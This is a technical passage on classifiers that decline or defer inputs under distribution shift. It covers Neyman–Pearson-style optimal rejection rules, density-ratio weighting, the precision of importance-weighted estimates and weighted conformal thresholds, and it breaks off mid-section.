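When single inputs do have positive probability, choosing which ones to answer is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker with items of different weights and values tries to fit the most valuable combination into a bag of limited capacity. Suppose input $i$ has probability $p_i$ under $P$ and $q_i$ under $Q$. Answering it instead of declining it saves $p_i(c - e_i)$ and uses up $q_i$ of the limit $\delta$. If the hiker can cut items into pieces, the best solution is to take them in order of value per unit of weight, highest first,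 and cut the last one to fit. The rule with multiplier $k$ does the same with inputs, and randomisation corresponds to cutting the last item.

If the hiker has to take items whole, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Charusaie and Samadi prove this for deterministic rules under a budget on deferrals. They consider an expert who is always right, so deferring input $i$ uses $p_i$ of the budget and prevents $p_i e_i$ errors. By choosing the probabilities and error rates, they can reproduce any knapsack problem. The same argument works for a limit on shifted acceptance, with $q_i$ as the weights and $p_i(c - e_i)$ as the values. The hardness here comes from the distribution of the data, whereas earlier hardness results for deferral came from restricting the models a designer may use.

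The result concerns the exact optimum and matters little to a designer if every input is rare. Sorting the inputs by value per unit leaves at most one that the best randomised rule rejects only some of the time. Always rejecting that input raises the expected loss by at most $p_i(c - e_i)$, which is small when $p_i$ is small.

### Why minimising the Lagrangian is not enough

Designers often solve constrained problems by finding the best multiplier and then minimising the Lagrangian for it. In the three-cell example with $k = 0.1$, this gives no unique answer:

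| Treatment of the second cell | Average cost | Shifted acceptance | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all of it | 0.102 | 40% | 0.122 |
| Decline two thirds | 0.122 | 20% | 0.122 |
| Decline all of it | 0.132 | 10% | 0.122 |

A program that minimises the Lagrangian could return any of these rules, including the one with twice the permitted acceptance rate.

Charusaie and Samadi give a more extreme counterexample, based on the case described earlier of an expert who is always right and a classifier that can only guess between two labels. With a budget $b$ on deferrals and a multiplier $\lambda$, the Lagrangian is

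$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_P[r] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_P[r] - b\big).$$

The best multiplier is $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where the terms in $r$ cancel and the Lagrangian equals $(1-b)/2$ for every rule. This is the lowest error rate that the budget allows. But the rule that never defers also minimises the Lagrangian, and its error rate is one half. The multiplier therefore gives the right value of the objective but does not identify a rule that achieves it.

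In an appendix to the published version of their paper, Narasimhan and colleagues argue that a multiplier is enough for rules that never randomise if the densities and class probabilities are continuous, and they warn that a suitable multiplier may not exist for discrete distributions. For their proof to hold, the score that they compare with the multiplier must also not be constant over any region with positive probability. For example, if $P$ and $Q$ are both uniform on the same interval and every input has the same class probabilities, then all these functions are continuous but every input has the same score. A threshold therefore declines either everything or nothing.

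### The generalised Neyman–Pearson theorem

Charusaie and Samadi avoid the problem by proving a theorem about the rules themselves. It covers any number of constraints, written with the embedding functions introduced earlier. Let $f_j(x)$ be the probability that the system produces output $j$, where the last output is deferral. The system should

$$\max_f\ \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sum_j f_j\,\psi_{0,j}\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sum_j f_j\,\psi_{i,j}\Big] \le \delta_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

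The function $\psi_0$ contains the expected reward of each output, and $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_m$ contain the contributions to the constraints. Different rules give different values of the $m$ averages. The theorem requires the point $(\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m)$ to be an interior point of the set of achievable values, meaning that some rule also achieves every nearby point. There are then numbers $k_1, \dots, k_m$ such that the following rule, with suitable randomisation at ties, is the best of all rules that meet every constraint with equality:

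$$\text{choose the output } j \text{ with the largest value of } \psi_{0,j}(x) - \sum_{i=1}^m k_i\,\psi_{i,j}(x).$$

If none of the $k_i$ is negative, the rule is also optimal for the original problem, which allows the averages to fall below their limits. Conversely, every optimal rule that meets all the constraints with equality has this form, except possibly on a set of inputs with probability zero.

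The interior-point condition excludes cases in which no finite multiplier works. Suppose that brightness $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ under $P$, that $w(x) = 2x$, and that the classifier never errs. A limit of $\delta = 0$ requires it to decline almost every image. But the rule declines an image only when $2kx > c$, so for every finite $k$ the classifier still answers images darker than $c/(2k)$, including a few from $Q$. With several constraints, the condition also excludes redundant ones. A designer who limits the acceptance rate under $Q$ and also requires a minimum rejection rate under $Q$ has stated one requirement twice. The achievable pairs of acceptance and rejection rates then lie on a line, which has no interior in the plane.

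A negative multiplier means the constraint is not binding. In the three-cell example with $c = 0.15$, Chow's rule declines the second cell and has a shifted acceptance rate of 70%. Raising that rate to exactly 90% would require $k = -0.05$. But 70% is already within a limit of 90%, so the designer should keep Chow's rule.

For deferral, the reward for each label is its probability, and the reward for deferring is the probability that the expert is right, $P(y = m \mid x)$. With the weight $w(x)$ on every label and 0 on deferral, the theorem gives the rule to defer when

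$$P(y = m \mid x) > \max_j P(y = j \mid x) - k\,w(x).$$

The expert's chance of being right replaces $1 - c$. In terms of errors, the classifier defers when $e(x) + k\,w(x) > e_H(x)$. On the earlier scan, the classifier has a 25% chance of error and the radiologist 30%, so with $k = 0.1$ the scan should go to the radiologist if its density ratio is above 0.5.

Because the weight is the same for every label, the constraint does not affect which label the classifier gives. A designer can therefore train the classifier first and add the rejection rule later. Fairness constraints do not allow this separation. For example, Charusaie and Samadi find that under demographic parity the best classifier uses a different threshold for each group, and the deferral rule depends on those thresholds.

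### Finding the multiplier from data

Charusaie and Samadi turn the theorem into a post-processing algorithm, which leaves the trained models as they are and combines their outputs. For one constraint it works as follows:

1. Write the embedding functions in terms of scores, such as class probabilities, the expert's chance of being right and the density ratio.
2. Estimate these scores on the training data with ordinary classification or regression methods.
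3. For a candidate $k$, apply the resulting rule to separate validation data and calculate the average value of the constraint.
4. Find the smallest $k$ for which this average is at most $\delta$. If there is none, report that the constraint is infeasible.
5. Check whether the average jumps at this $k$. If it does, randomise between the two outputs that tie there.

The average never increases as $k$ grows, so a designer can carry out step 4 by repeatedly halving the range of candidates instead of trying them all. With several constraints, the algorithm tries every combination of multipliers and ways of breaking ties.

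For step 5, let $A_-$ be the shifted acceptance rate for multipliers just below $k$ and $A_+$ the rate when the classifier declines all tied inputs. It should answer a tied input with probability

$$\frac{\delta - A_+}{A_- - A_+}.$$

In the three-cell example this is $(0.2 - 0.1)/(0.4 - 0.1) = \tfrac{1}{3}$, as before. The last lines of the published algorithm pick the output with the higher probability, which removes the randomisation. For $\delta = 0.3$ the classifier should answer two thirds of the second cell, but these lines would make it answer the whole cell, giving a rate of 40%, which is over the limit. An implementation should instead draw the output at random according to the probabilities.

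Charusaie and Samadi show that marking each training case "defer" or "keep" and training a model to predict the marks discards necessary information. Suppose a designer marks a case "defer" only if the expert is right and the classifier is wrong, and that this holds for a third of cases in each of two populations. On the remaining cases, both are right in the first population, but only the classifier is right in the second. The marks are equally frequent in both populations, yet always deferring produces no errors in the first and a two-thirds error rate in the second, where never deferring would keep the error rate to one third.

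The experiments with the algorithm used fairness constraints, so they provide no direct evidence about density ratios. On COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants reoffend, the algorithm reached lower levels of unfairness than two earlier methods, though it was not necessarily more accurate when unfairness was unrestricted. On a census data set with a simulated expert, the rules satisfied their constraints on test data. An OOD constraint is harder in one respect, because the designer must also estimate the density ratio.

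### Why a threshold on confidence can fail

A rule based on confidence alone ignores $w$. In the three-cell example, it declines the second cell first, because the classifier errs most there. It must then decline five sixths of the third cell to reach the 20% limit. This gives a false rejection rate of 38% and an average cost of about 0.129, compared with 30% and 0.122 for the best rule.

The loss can be much larger. For open-set classification with $c_{in} + c_{out} = 1$, Lemma 3.2 of Narasimhan and colleagues states that the best rule declines when $t(x)$, the probability that an input in use belongs to the missing class, exceeds

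$$t^* = \frac{z}{1+z}, \qquad z = \frac{c_{in}}{c_{out}} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

This follows from the density-ratio threshold and the formula for $w(x)$ in terms of $t(x)$. The lemma also expresses the rule in terms of confidence. A classifier trained without the missing class divides the probability of each known class by $1 - t(x)$, so that the known classes add up to 1. Its confidence is therefore

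$$\max_y P(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{highest probability of a known class in use}}{1 - t(x)}.$$

For a given numerator, confidence rises with the probability of the missing class. The best rule thus declines when confidence is above a certain level for that input, whereas the usual baseline declines when it is below a fixed level. Two images show the effect, with $t^* = 0.5$:

| | Cat | Dog | Aeroplane | Confidence of a cat–dog classifier | Best decision |
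|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.67 | Answer |
| Second image | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Decline |

Any confidence threshold that rejects the second image also rejects the first. Reversing the threshold would not generally solve the problem, because the level in the lemma varies by input and depends on probabilities the classifier never learned.

Confidence is the same for every input when the known classes are equally likely, as they are for the earlier images with a 1% and a 99% chance of showing an aeroplane. Suppose each kind makes up half of the images in use. Declining the second kind gives a shifted acceptance rate of 1% and a false rejection rate of 1%. A classifier that uses only confidence has to decline images at random, so to keep the shifted acceptance rate within a 5% limit it must decline 95% of the aeroplanes and 95% of the cats and dogs.

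Lemma 3.4 generalizes this, but it shows only that for some class probabilities, the confidence baseline disagrees with the best rule at every threshold. On many real data sets, unfamiliar images do receive lower confidence, so the baseline works to some extent. Narasimhan and colleagues add that thresholds on the network's largest raw output can also fail, because that output contains no information about $Q$ either.

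### A straight line between two scores

In their 2024 paper, Franc and colleagues reach a similar rule for their weighted sum of selective risk and shifted acceptance, with weights of $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, when the classifier must answer at least a share $\tau$ of inputs from $P$. For $\alpha$ below 1, the best rule declines when

$$e(x) + \frac{\alpha\,\tau}{1-\alpha}\,w(x) > \lambda,$$

and may have to randomise when the two sides are equal. The result holds for any classifier, not just the most accurate one, and for losses other than the error rate if $e(x)$ is the expected loss on $x$.

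The boundary between answering and declining is a straight line when inputs are plotted by expected loss and density ratio. In this formulation, the designer fixes the slope by choosing $\alpha$ and $\tau$, and the data determine the threshold $\lambda$. For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.9$, the multiplier on the density ratio is 0.9. If the problem instead has a refusal cost and a limit on shifted acceptance, the threshold $c$ is fixed and the data determine the slope.

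A linear rule also differs from SIRC, an earlier method that multiplies an uncertainty score by a factor based on an OOD score. When confidence is at its maximum, the uncertainty score is zero, so the product is also zero and SIRC never rejects that input before the others, however unfamiliar it is. A linear rule adds the two scores, so a large density ratio can outweigh maximum confidence.

Franc and colleagues compared the rules on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with difficult images from other classes as $Q$. With each rule answering 90% of the ImageNet photographs, the average of selective risk and shifted acceptance was 13.9% for the linear rule, 15.5% for SIRC, 15.1% for the density ratio alone and 45.3% for confidence alone. Most of the improvement over confidence came from using the density ratio, which was itself estimated by a trained model. The choice between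 adding and multiplying mattered less.

### Other rules that use a density ratio

The best rule depends on $e(x)$, the chance of error on each input. Suppose instead that the designer knows only the average error under $P$ and wants protection wherever the errors may lie. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the classifier answers $x$, and assume that each input has the same chance of error under both distributions. The share of $Q$ that the classifier answers wrongly is then

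$$\mathbb{E}_Q[a\,e] = \mathbb{E}_P[a\,w\,e].$$

In the worst case, all the errors fall where $a(x)\,w(x)$ is largest. To keep the share at or below $d$ times the average error under $P$, however the errors are distributed, the designer needs $a(x)\,w(x) \le d$ for every input. The classifier that answers most often under this condition has

$$a(x) = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{d}{w(x)}\right\}.$$

This conservative rule sets a separate cap on the chance of answering each input, while the constrained rule limits only an average. It has some chance of answering every input with a finite weight, and it never answers inputs outside the support of $P$. In the three-cell example, $d = 0.25$ gives a shifted acceptance rate of 20%. The classifier answers all of the first cell, a quarter of the second and about 4% of the third. The average cost is 0.124, slightly above the optimum of 0.122, because the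 rule does not use the cells' error rates. However, the share of wrong answers under $Q$ cannot exceed a quarter of the average error under $P$, even if the designer's estimates for the cells are wrong. The corresponding factor for the optimal rule is a third.

If a refusal costs $\kappa$ times the average error under $P$, the designer can also choose $d$ to minimise the worst-case total,

$$d + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\max\left\{0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{w}\right\}\right].$$

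For $\kappa = 5$, the best value in the three-cell example is $d = 1$. The classifier then answers the first two cells and a sixth of the third.

In the work of Soen, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, a density ratio serves another purpose. They start with a trained classifier and look for an idealised distribution $I$ on which it would perform well, with a penalty for departing from $P$. Their rule declines an input when the ratio of $I$ to $P$ is small. If the penalty is a multiple $\lambda$ of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the ratio is

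$$\rho(x) = \frac{e^{-L(x)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-L/\lambda}\big]},$$

where $L(x)$ is the classifier's expected loss on $x$. Since $\rho$ falls as the loss rises, a threshold on $\rho$ is a threshold on expected loss. Soen and colleagues prove that for an optimal classifier it reproduces Chow's rule.

Their ratio therefore carries no information about $Q$. With $L = e$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the three cells have ratios of about 1.44, 0.24 and 0.65. The classifier declines the second cell first, although the third is most typical of $Q$. A designer could use this method to decline difficult inputs from $P$, but it does not supply the weights needed to limit acceptance of shifted inputs.

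## How precise the weighted estimate is

The best rule and its multiplier depend on averages over $P$, but the designer has only a sample of $n$ inputs. The resulting error depends on which of two forms the designer uses for the constraint. For the same rule and sample, one form can give an estimate hundreds of times more precise than the other. The analysis assumes that the designer knows the weights exactly, that $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, and that the rule is deterministic and was fixed before sampling.

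### Variance and effective sample size

Write $A$ and $R$ for the true shifted acceptance and rejection rates. Their estimates are averages of $n$ independent terms, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{A}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_P[w^2(1-r)] - A^2}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_P[w^2\,r] - R^2}{n}.$$

The variance depends on the squared weights, so a few large weights can dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, also write this variance as an average under $Q$, using $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2(1-r)] = \mathbb{E}_Q[w(1-r)]$. The precision of $\hat{A}$ therefore depends on the weights of the inputs that the classifier answers, and the precision of $\hat{R}$ on the weights of those it declines.

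A common summary of all the weights is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]}.$$

The effective sample size is the number of inputs from $P$ divided by 1 plus the $\chi^2$ divergence of $Q$ from $P$, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For a rejection rule unrelated to the weights, it is roughly the number of inputs from $Q$ that would give the same precision by direct counting. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) uses this divergence in both a sufficient and a necessary sample size for estimating averages of bounded functions, such as a rejection rule.

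In the three-cell example, $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$ is about 3.9, so 1,000 inputs from $P$ have an effective size of about 255. But a rule that declines the third cell is closely related to the weights, and its two estimates differ in precision, with a standard error of 0.057 for $\hat{R}$ and 0.013 for $\hat{A}$. In the earlier sample, which had 110 inputs from the third cell instead of 100, $\hat{R}$ was too high by 0.06 and $\hat{A}$ was too low by only 0.002.

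### A Gaussian example

Let $P$ be the standard normal distribution and $Q$ a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and the same standard deviation of 1. Then

$$w(x) = e^{\mu x - \mu^2/2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_P[w^2] = e^{\mu^2}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$, the effective sample size falls quickly as the distributions move apart:

| $\mu$ | $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,679 |
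| 2 | 55 | 183 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 1.2 |

The acceptance form $\hat{A}$ can be precise even at $\mu = 3$, where the sample looks worthless. If the classifier declines every input above 1.645, its false rejection rate is 5% and its true acceptance rate on shifted inputs is 0.088. The acceptance form estimates this acceptance rate with a standard error of about 0.002. The designer would need about 17,000 inputs from $Q$ to estimate it as precisely by counting. The rejection form $1 - \hat{R}$ has a standard error of about 0.9, which makes it useless for estimating a quantity between 0 and 1.

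Accepted inputs are common under $P$, and all have weights below 1.55. The rejection form instead relies on the upper tail. Half of $Q$ lies above 3, where a sample of 10,000 from $P$ has only about 13 inputs, each with a weight of at least 90.

A typical error is smaller than 0.9, though, because half of $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$ comes from inputs above 6, which appear in only about one sample in 100,000. One such input would add at least 73 to the estimated rate. About 73% of samples contain no input above 4, where 16% of $Q$ lies. In these samples, $\hat{R}$ averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.14, but the true rejection rate is 0.91, so the designer usually concludes that the classifier answers about 25% of $Q$ when it answers 9%.

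### A cap on the weights of accepted inputs

The small weights in the acceptance form are a general feature of the best rule, which never answers an input whose weight exceeds $c/k$. Let $M$ be any upper limit on the accepted weights. Each term $w(x_i)(1-r(x_i))$ then lies between 0 and $M$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of such terms falls short of its mean by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2/M^2}$. Setting this probability to $\beta$ gives a one-sided bound that holds with probability at least $1-\beta$:

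$$A \le \hat{A} + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}.$$

In the Gaussian example with $\beta = 5\%$, the margin is about 0.019, so an estimate of 0.088 guarantees a true rate below 0.107.

Because the terms are never negative and their mean square is at most $MA$, the probability that the estimate falls short by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-nt^2/(2MA)}$. This tighter bound reduces the margin to about 0.01.

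A trained network does not automatically satisfy the cap. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) describes two normal distributions so far apart that nearly every sample from one has only negligible weights. The estimated probabilities of an event and its complement are then both close to zero. With $\mu = 10$, a classifier that answers everything has $\hat{A} \approx 0$ in almost every sample, although its true acceptance rate is 1. The designer can prevent this by rejecting every input whose weight exceeds a chosen $M$, whatever the network's score. Since the weights average 1 under $P$, such inputs make up at most $1/M$ of $P$.

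### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Dividing $\hat{A}$ by the average weight in the sample is the only option if the designer knows the weights only up to a constant factor. But the average weight includes the declined inputs, so their large weights affect the estimate again. For large $n$, the variance of the normalised estimate is approximately

$$\frac{(1-2A)\,\mathbb{E}_P[w^2(1-r)] + A^2\,\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]}{n}.$$

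In the Gaussian example the first term of the numerator is 0.04 and the second is 62. The standard error is 0.079, nearly as large as the rate itself:

| Estimate of the shifted acceptance rate | Three cells, $n = 1{,}000$ | Gaussian, $\mu = 3$, $n = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.4 | 0.088 |
| Standard error of $\hat{A}$ | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Standard error of $\hat{A}$ divided by the average weight | 0.026 | 0.079 |
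| Standard error of $1-\hat{R}$ | 0.057 | 0.90 |

Normalising thus improves on the rejection form but is worse than the acceptance form. It usually makes the estimated acceptance rate slightly too high, because most Gaussian samples have an average weight below 1. But about one sample in 350 contains an input above 5, which adds more than 3.6 to the average weight and reduces the estimate to about 0.02 or less. A rule that violates the limit could pass on such a sample.

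### Clipping large weights

Clipping replaces each weight $w$ with $\min(w, B)$ for some level $B$. In the acceptance form, clipping has no effect if $B$ is at least as large as every accepted weight. A lower $B$ makes the estimated acceptance rate too low on average, which is the unsafe direction.

In the rejection form, clipping reduces the variance but also reduces the estimated rejection rate. The designer therefore overestimates acceptance, which is safe but can be costly:

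| Clipping level $B$ | Average $\hat{R}$ (true rate 0.91) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Because the full weights average 1, the designer can calculate how much weight clipping has removed: 1 minus the average clipped weight. Suppose that the classifier declines every input whose weight exceeds $B$, so that all the missing weight belongs to declined inputs. Adding it to the clipped $\hat{R}$ and subtracting the result from 1 leaves

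$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min\big(w(x_i), B\big)\big(1-r(x_i)\big) = \hat{A}.$$

The corrected rejection form is the acceptance form.

### How large a sample is enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that variance often suggests a far larger sample than an accurate estimate needs. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log w$ under $Q$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_Q[\log w].$$

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a sample of about $e^L$ is necessary and sufficient, where $L$ is the mean of $\log w$ under $Q$, when $\log w$ varies little under $Q$ compared with $L$. If the sample is much smaller than $e^L$, the average weight is very likely to be well below 1. The estimated rejection rate of a rule that rejects every input equals this average, so the rule appears to accept some inputs from $Q$.

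One of their examples compares the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin and of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their formulas give a suggested sample size of about 3,700 based on the divergence and about 2.8 million based on the variance. For the Gaussian example with $\mu = 3$, the corresponding sizes are $e^{4.5} \approx 90$ and $e^9 \approx 8{,}100$. The smaller figure is only a rough guide here, because $\log w$ has a standard deviation of 3 under $Q$, which corresponds to a factor of about 20 in either direction.

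*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that the variance can even be infinite while the divergence is small. For instance, $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$ is infinite but $e^L$ is only about 2.2 in the earlier example where $Q$ has twice the standard deviation of $P$. A small $e^L$ does not guarantee quick convergence. In the general guarantee of Chatterjee and Diaconis, the part of the error that depends directly on the sample size shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many inputs. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives necessary sample sizes from both divergences, each for a different class of functions.

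Another theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis covers the probability of a single event and suits the acceptance form better. It replaces $Q$ with $Q$ restricted to that event, which reduces $e^L$ from 90 to about 4.4 for the accepted inputs in the Gaussian example. With 10,000 inputs, the theorem bounds the average absolute error of $\hat{A}$ at 14.5% of the true rate. The actual standard error is about 2.5% of the true rate.

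The designer cannot reliably judge the rejection form by estimating its variance from the sample, because the inputs that cause most of the variance are usually missing. In a Gaussian sample with no input above 4, the estimated standard error of $\hat{R}$ is typically near 0.14, but the true value is 0.9. Estimates of the effective sample size are unreliable for the same reason. A common formula, which *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) mentions, divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. It gives roughly 40 in these samples, but the true value is 1.2.

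Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest instead checking the largest weight's share of the sum of all weights. They average this share over repeated samples and suggest keeping it below a threshold such as 1%. In a typical Gaussian sample, the largest weight makes up about 12% of the total, so the check gives a warning. Among accepted inputs alone, it makes up about 0.2%. The check can still miss a problem. If one value out of a million holds half of $Q$ and the rest share the other half equally, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss that value and contain only weights of one half, so the check gives no warning.

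### Bounds for learning with weights

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri study a learner that chooses among many classifiers by their weighted training error. For a single classifier, a loss between 0 and 1 and weights no larger than $W$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\beta$ the true loss under $Q$ exceeds its weighted estimate by at most

$$\frac{2W\ln(1/\beta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]\ln(1/\beta)}{n}}.$$

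Choosing from a finite set of $N$ classifiers adds $\ln N$ to $\ln(1/\beta)$. The largest weight appears only in the first term, which shrinks faster, so for large samples the bound depends mainly on the mean square. For the three cells with $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 5\%$, the bound is 0.165, whereas Hoeffding's inequality with $W = 6$ gives 0.232. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.039 for the acceptance form, where the largest accepted weight is 1.

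Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If the set contains a classifier with a loss of 1 on every input, then with some fixed positive probability at least one estimate in the set is off by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[w^2] - 1}{4n}}$$

or more. For shifted acceptance, the corresponding rule answers everything. A designer who excludes rules that answer high-weight inputs avoids this case.

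When the weights have no upper limit but a finite mean square, the error margin is still guaranteed to shrink, but at the slower rate of $n^{-3/8}$ up to logarithmic factors. The constants in this guarantee are large, so the margin can be wide even with many inputs. For threshold rules on a single score, it is about 0.34 in the Gaussian example with $\mu = 1$ and 10,000 inputs. At $\mu = 3$ it is nearly 19, which is uninformative because a rate lies between 0 and 1.

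In an experiment with mixtures of two normal distributions, the learner's performance depended strongly on the width of the training distribution. When the training distribution's standard deviation was 0.3 times that of the target distribution, a learner with 5,000 training points still had an error rate near 50%. When the ratio was 0.75, learning succeeded fairly quickly. For normal distributions, the weights have a finite mean square only if this ratio exceeds about 0.71.

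### The guarantees of Charusaie and Samadi

Charusaie and Samadi prove two guarantees for their post-processing algorithm. If a rule keeps the constrained quantity within a limit $\delta$ on $n$ validation inputs, the quantity's true value is at most $\delta + d_n$ with high probability, where $d_n$ shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{(\log n)/n}$ (Theorem 5.1). Theorem 5.3 bounds how far the rule's objective falls short of the optimum.

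The first theorem assumes only that the embedding functions are bounded, but its proof uses a bound of 1. The second theorem states this bound explicitly. Under any shift, the density ratio exceeds 1 somewhere, so it violates the bound.

If the weights have a maximum $W$, the designer can divide both sides of the constraint by it:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\frac{w}{W}\,(1-r)\Big] \le \frac{\delta}{W}.$$

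The theorem now applies with a margin of $d_n$ on the rescaled constraint. Multiplying by $W$ again gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[1-r] \le \delta + W d_n.$$

If the largest weight is $W$, keeping the original margin takes $W^2$ times as many validation inputs, ignoring the logarithm. The road camera's largest weight is 20, so it needs 400 times as many. In the Gaussian example, the weights have no upper bound, so rescaling is impossible.

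Even without the factor $W$, the constants in the proof are large. For a classifier with two labels and the option to defer, one of the two terms of $d_n$ is already 0.92 at 95% confidence with 10,000 validation inputs. Reducing this term to 0.01 would take about 85 million inputs, or 34 billion for the road camera.

Rescaling affects the second theorem more. One term in its bound multiplies $d_n$ by an upper limit on the multiplier $k$, and this limit grows by a factor of $W$ because the rescaled constraint needs a larger multiplier. Another term depends on how much the constraint changes when $k$ changes. If the two changes are proportional, that term grows by a factor of $W^2$.

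With a cap on accepted weights, the designer could replace $W$ with the smaller $M$. The proof of the first theorem does not use such a cap because it covers every value of $k$, including $k = 0$, where the classifier may answer inputs with the largest weights.

### Weighted conformal methods

Conformal prediction produces sets of labels that contain the true label with a chosen probability. It computes a score for each held-out example and uses a quantile of these scores as a threshold. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani and colleagues adapted it to a changed input distribution by weighting the scores with the density ratio.

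The same calculation can limit how often the classifier accepts shifted inputs. Suppose the classifier answers when a score for how familiar the input is exceeds a threshold. Choosing the threshold so that a share $\delta$ of inputs from $Q$ score above it is a weighted quantile problem. The textbook account in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) requires the labels to depend on the inputs in the same way under both distributions, but a limit on acceptance doesn't need this assumption when the score uses only the input.

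The original guarantee holds on average over the held-out samples the designer might have drawn. Pournaderi (2026) explains in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that, without a shift, the threshold from a large sample is too lenient about half the time. A designer who deploys one classifier wants that classifier's rate to be below $\delta$ with, say, 95% confidence. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) had already given bounds of this kind, but they contained an unknown constant, so nobody could use them to certify a particular threshold.

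Pournaderi's bounds have explicit constants. With a largest weight of 4, a 5% limit and 95% confidence, a certificate based on Hoeffding's inequality needs about 9,600 held-out examples to be useful, and one based on the variance needs about 1,100. The variance bound depends on the average weight over the 5% of $Q$ with the largest weights. In one example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the training data and about 1% of $Q$, so its members have a weight of about 21, but the average over the top 5% of $Q$ is only 5.2. An earlier method by Park and colleagues keeps each example at random with a probability proportional to its weight. In this example, it would keep only about one in 21.

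Pournaderi also proves that no way of choosing a threshold can avoid an error of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]\,\delta(1-\delta)}{n}}$$

for every possible relation between scores and inputs. This seems to contradict the small error of $\hat{A}$ in the Gaussian example. However, the proof changes how the scores are distributed at each input, which is impossible when the score is a fixed function of the input. The rule in the example also declines the inputs with the largest weights.

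His main argument works for the acceptance form as well, and it lets the designer choose the rule from the same sample. Consider the best rules for different values of $k$. As $k$ increases, the classifier stops answering some inputs and never starts answering new ones. Suppose that the designer picks the smallest $k$ for which $\hat{A} \le \delta - \gamma$. If the true acceptance rate were above $\delta$, the chosen rule would answer everything that the rule with a true rate of exactly $\delta$ answers. The estimate for that second rule would then also be at most $\delta - \gamma$, which is too low by at least $\gamma$. Since the second rule does not depend on the sample, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this to

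$$e^{-2n\gamma^2/M^2},$$

provided that the designer declines every input with a weight above $M$.

In the Gaussian example with $\delta = 10\%$ and $M = 2$, the margin $\gamma$ is about 0.024 for 10,000 inputs at 95% confidence. The designer therefore aims for an estimated acceptance rate of about 7.6%. This raises the false rejection rate from 4.3%, the lowest possible for a 10% limit, to about 5.9%.

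Sometimes the designer wants to compare several limits before choosing one. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives guarantees that hold for a range of levels at once. These guarantees become exact as the sample grows, and there is also a finite-sample version for bounded weights.

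## Obtaining the weights, or the rate itself, from data

The preceding calculations assume that the designer knows the density ratio of every input, which usually has to be estimated from inputs drawn from $Q$. But a designer with a clean sample from $Q$ can estimate the shifted acceptance rate without weights, by running the classifier on the sample and computing the fraction of inputs it answers.

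### Counting answers on a clean sample

With 1,000 inputs from $Q$, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.039 at one-sided 95% confidence, if the designer chose the rule before looking at the sample. With this margin, certifying a 5% limit requires the classifier to answer at most 11 of the 1,000 inputs, while an exact binomial calculation allows up to 38.

Counting requires neither weights nor absolute continuity, so it also covers off-support inputs. In the four-cell example, weighting gave an acceptance rate of 0.2 for the classifier that declines just the third cell, but that classifier would answer about 600 of 1,000 inputs sampled from $Q$.

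Weights still help when the designer has only a description of $Q$. For the road camera, the designer can calculate them from the expected share of night images at the new site, before collecting a sample there. The low-density region of $P$ is a similar case because a formula defines it.

The designer also needs weights to choose a rule, because the best rule depends on the density ratio of each input. Counting accepted inputs only gives the acceptance rate of a rule that has already been chosen. With enough data, the designer can estimate $w$ from one sample of $Q$ to build the rule, then check the rule by counting how many inputs it accepts in another sample of $Q$.

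### Subtracting the ordinary inputs from a wild mixture

Clean samples from $Q$ are often unavailable, but a classifier in use receives a wild mixture, $(1-\pi)P + \pi Q$, whose inputs carry no mark of where they came from. Let $A_{\text{mix}}$ be the share of the mixture that the classifier answers and $A_P$ the share of $P$ that it answers. Then

$$A_{\text{mix}} = (1-\pi)\,A_P + \pi A, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = \frac{A_{\text{mix}} - (1-\pi)\,A_P}{\pi}.$$

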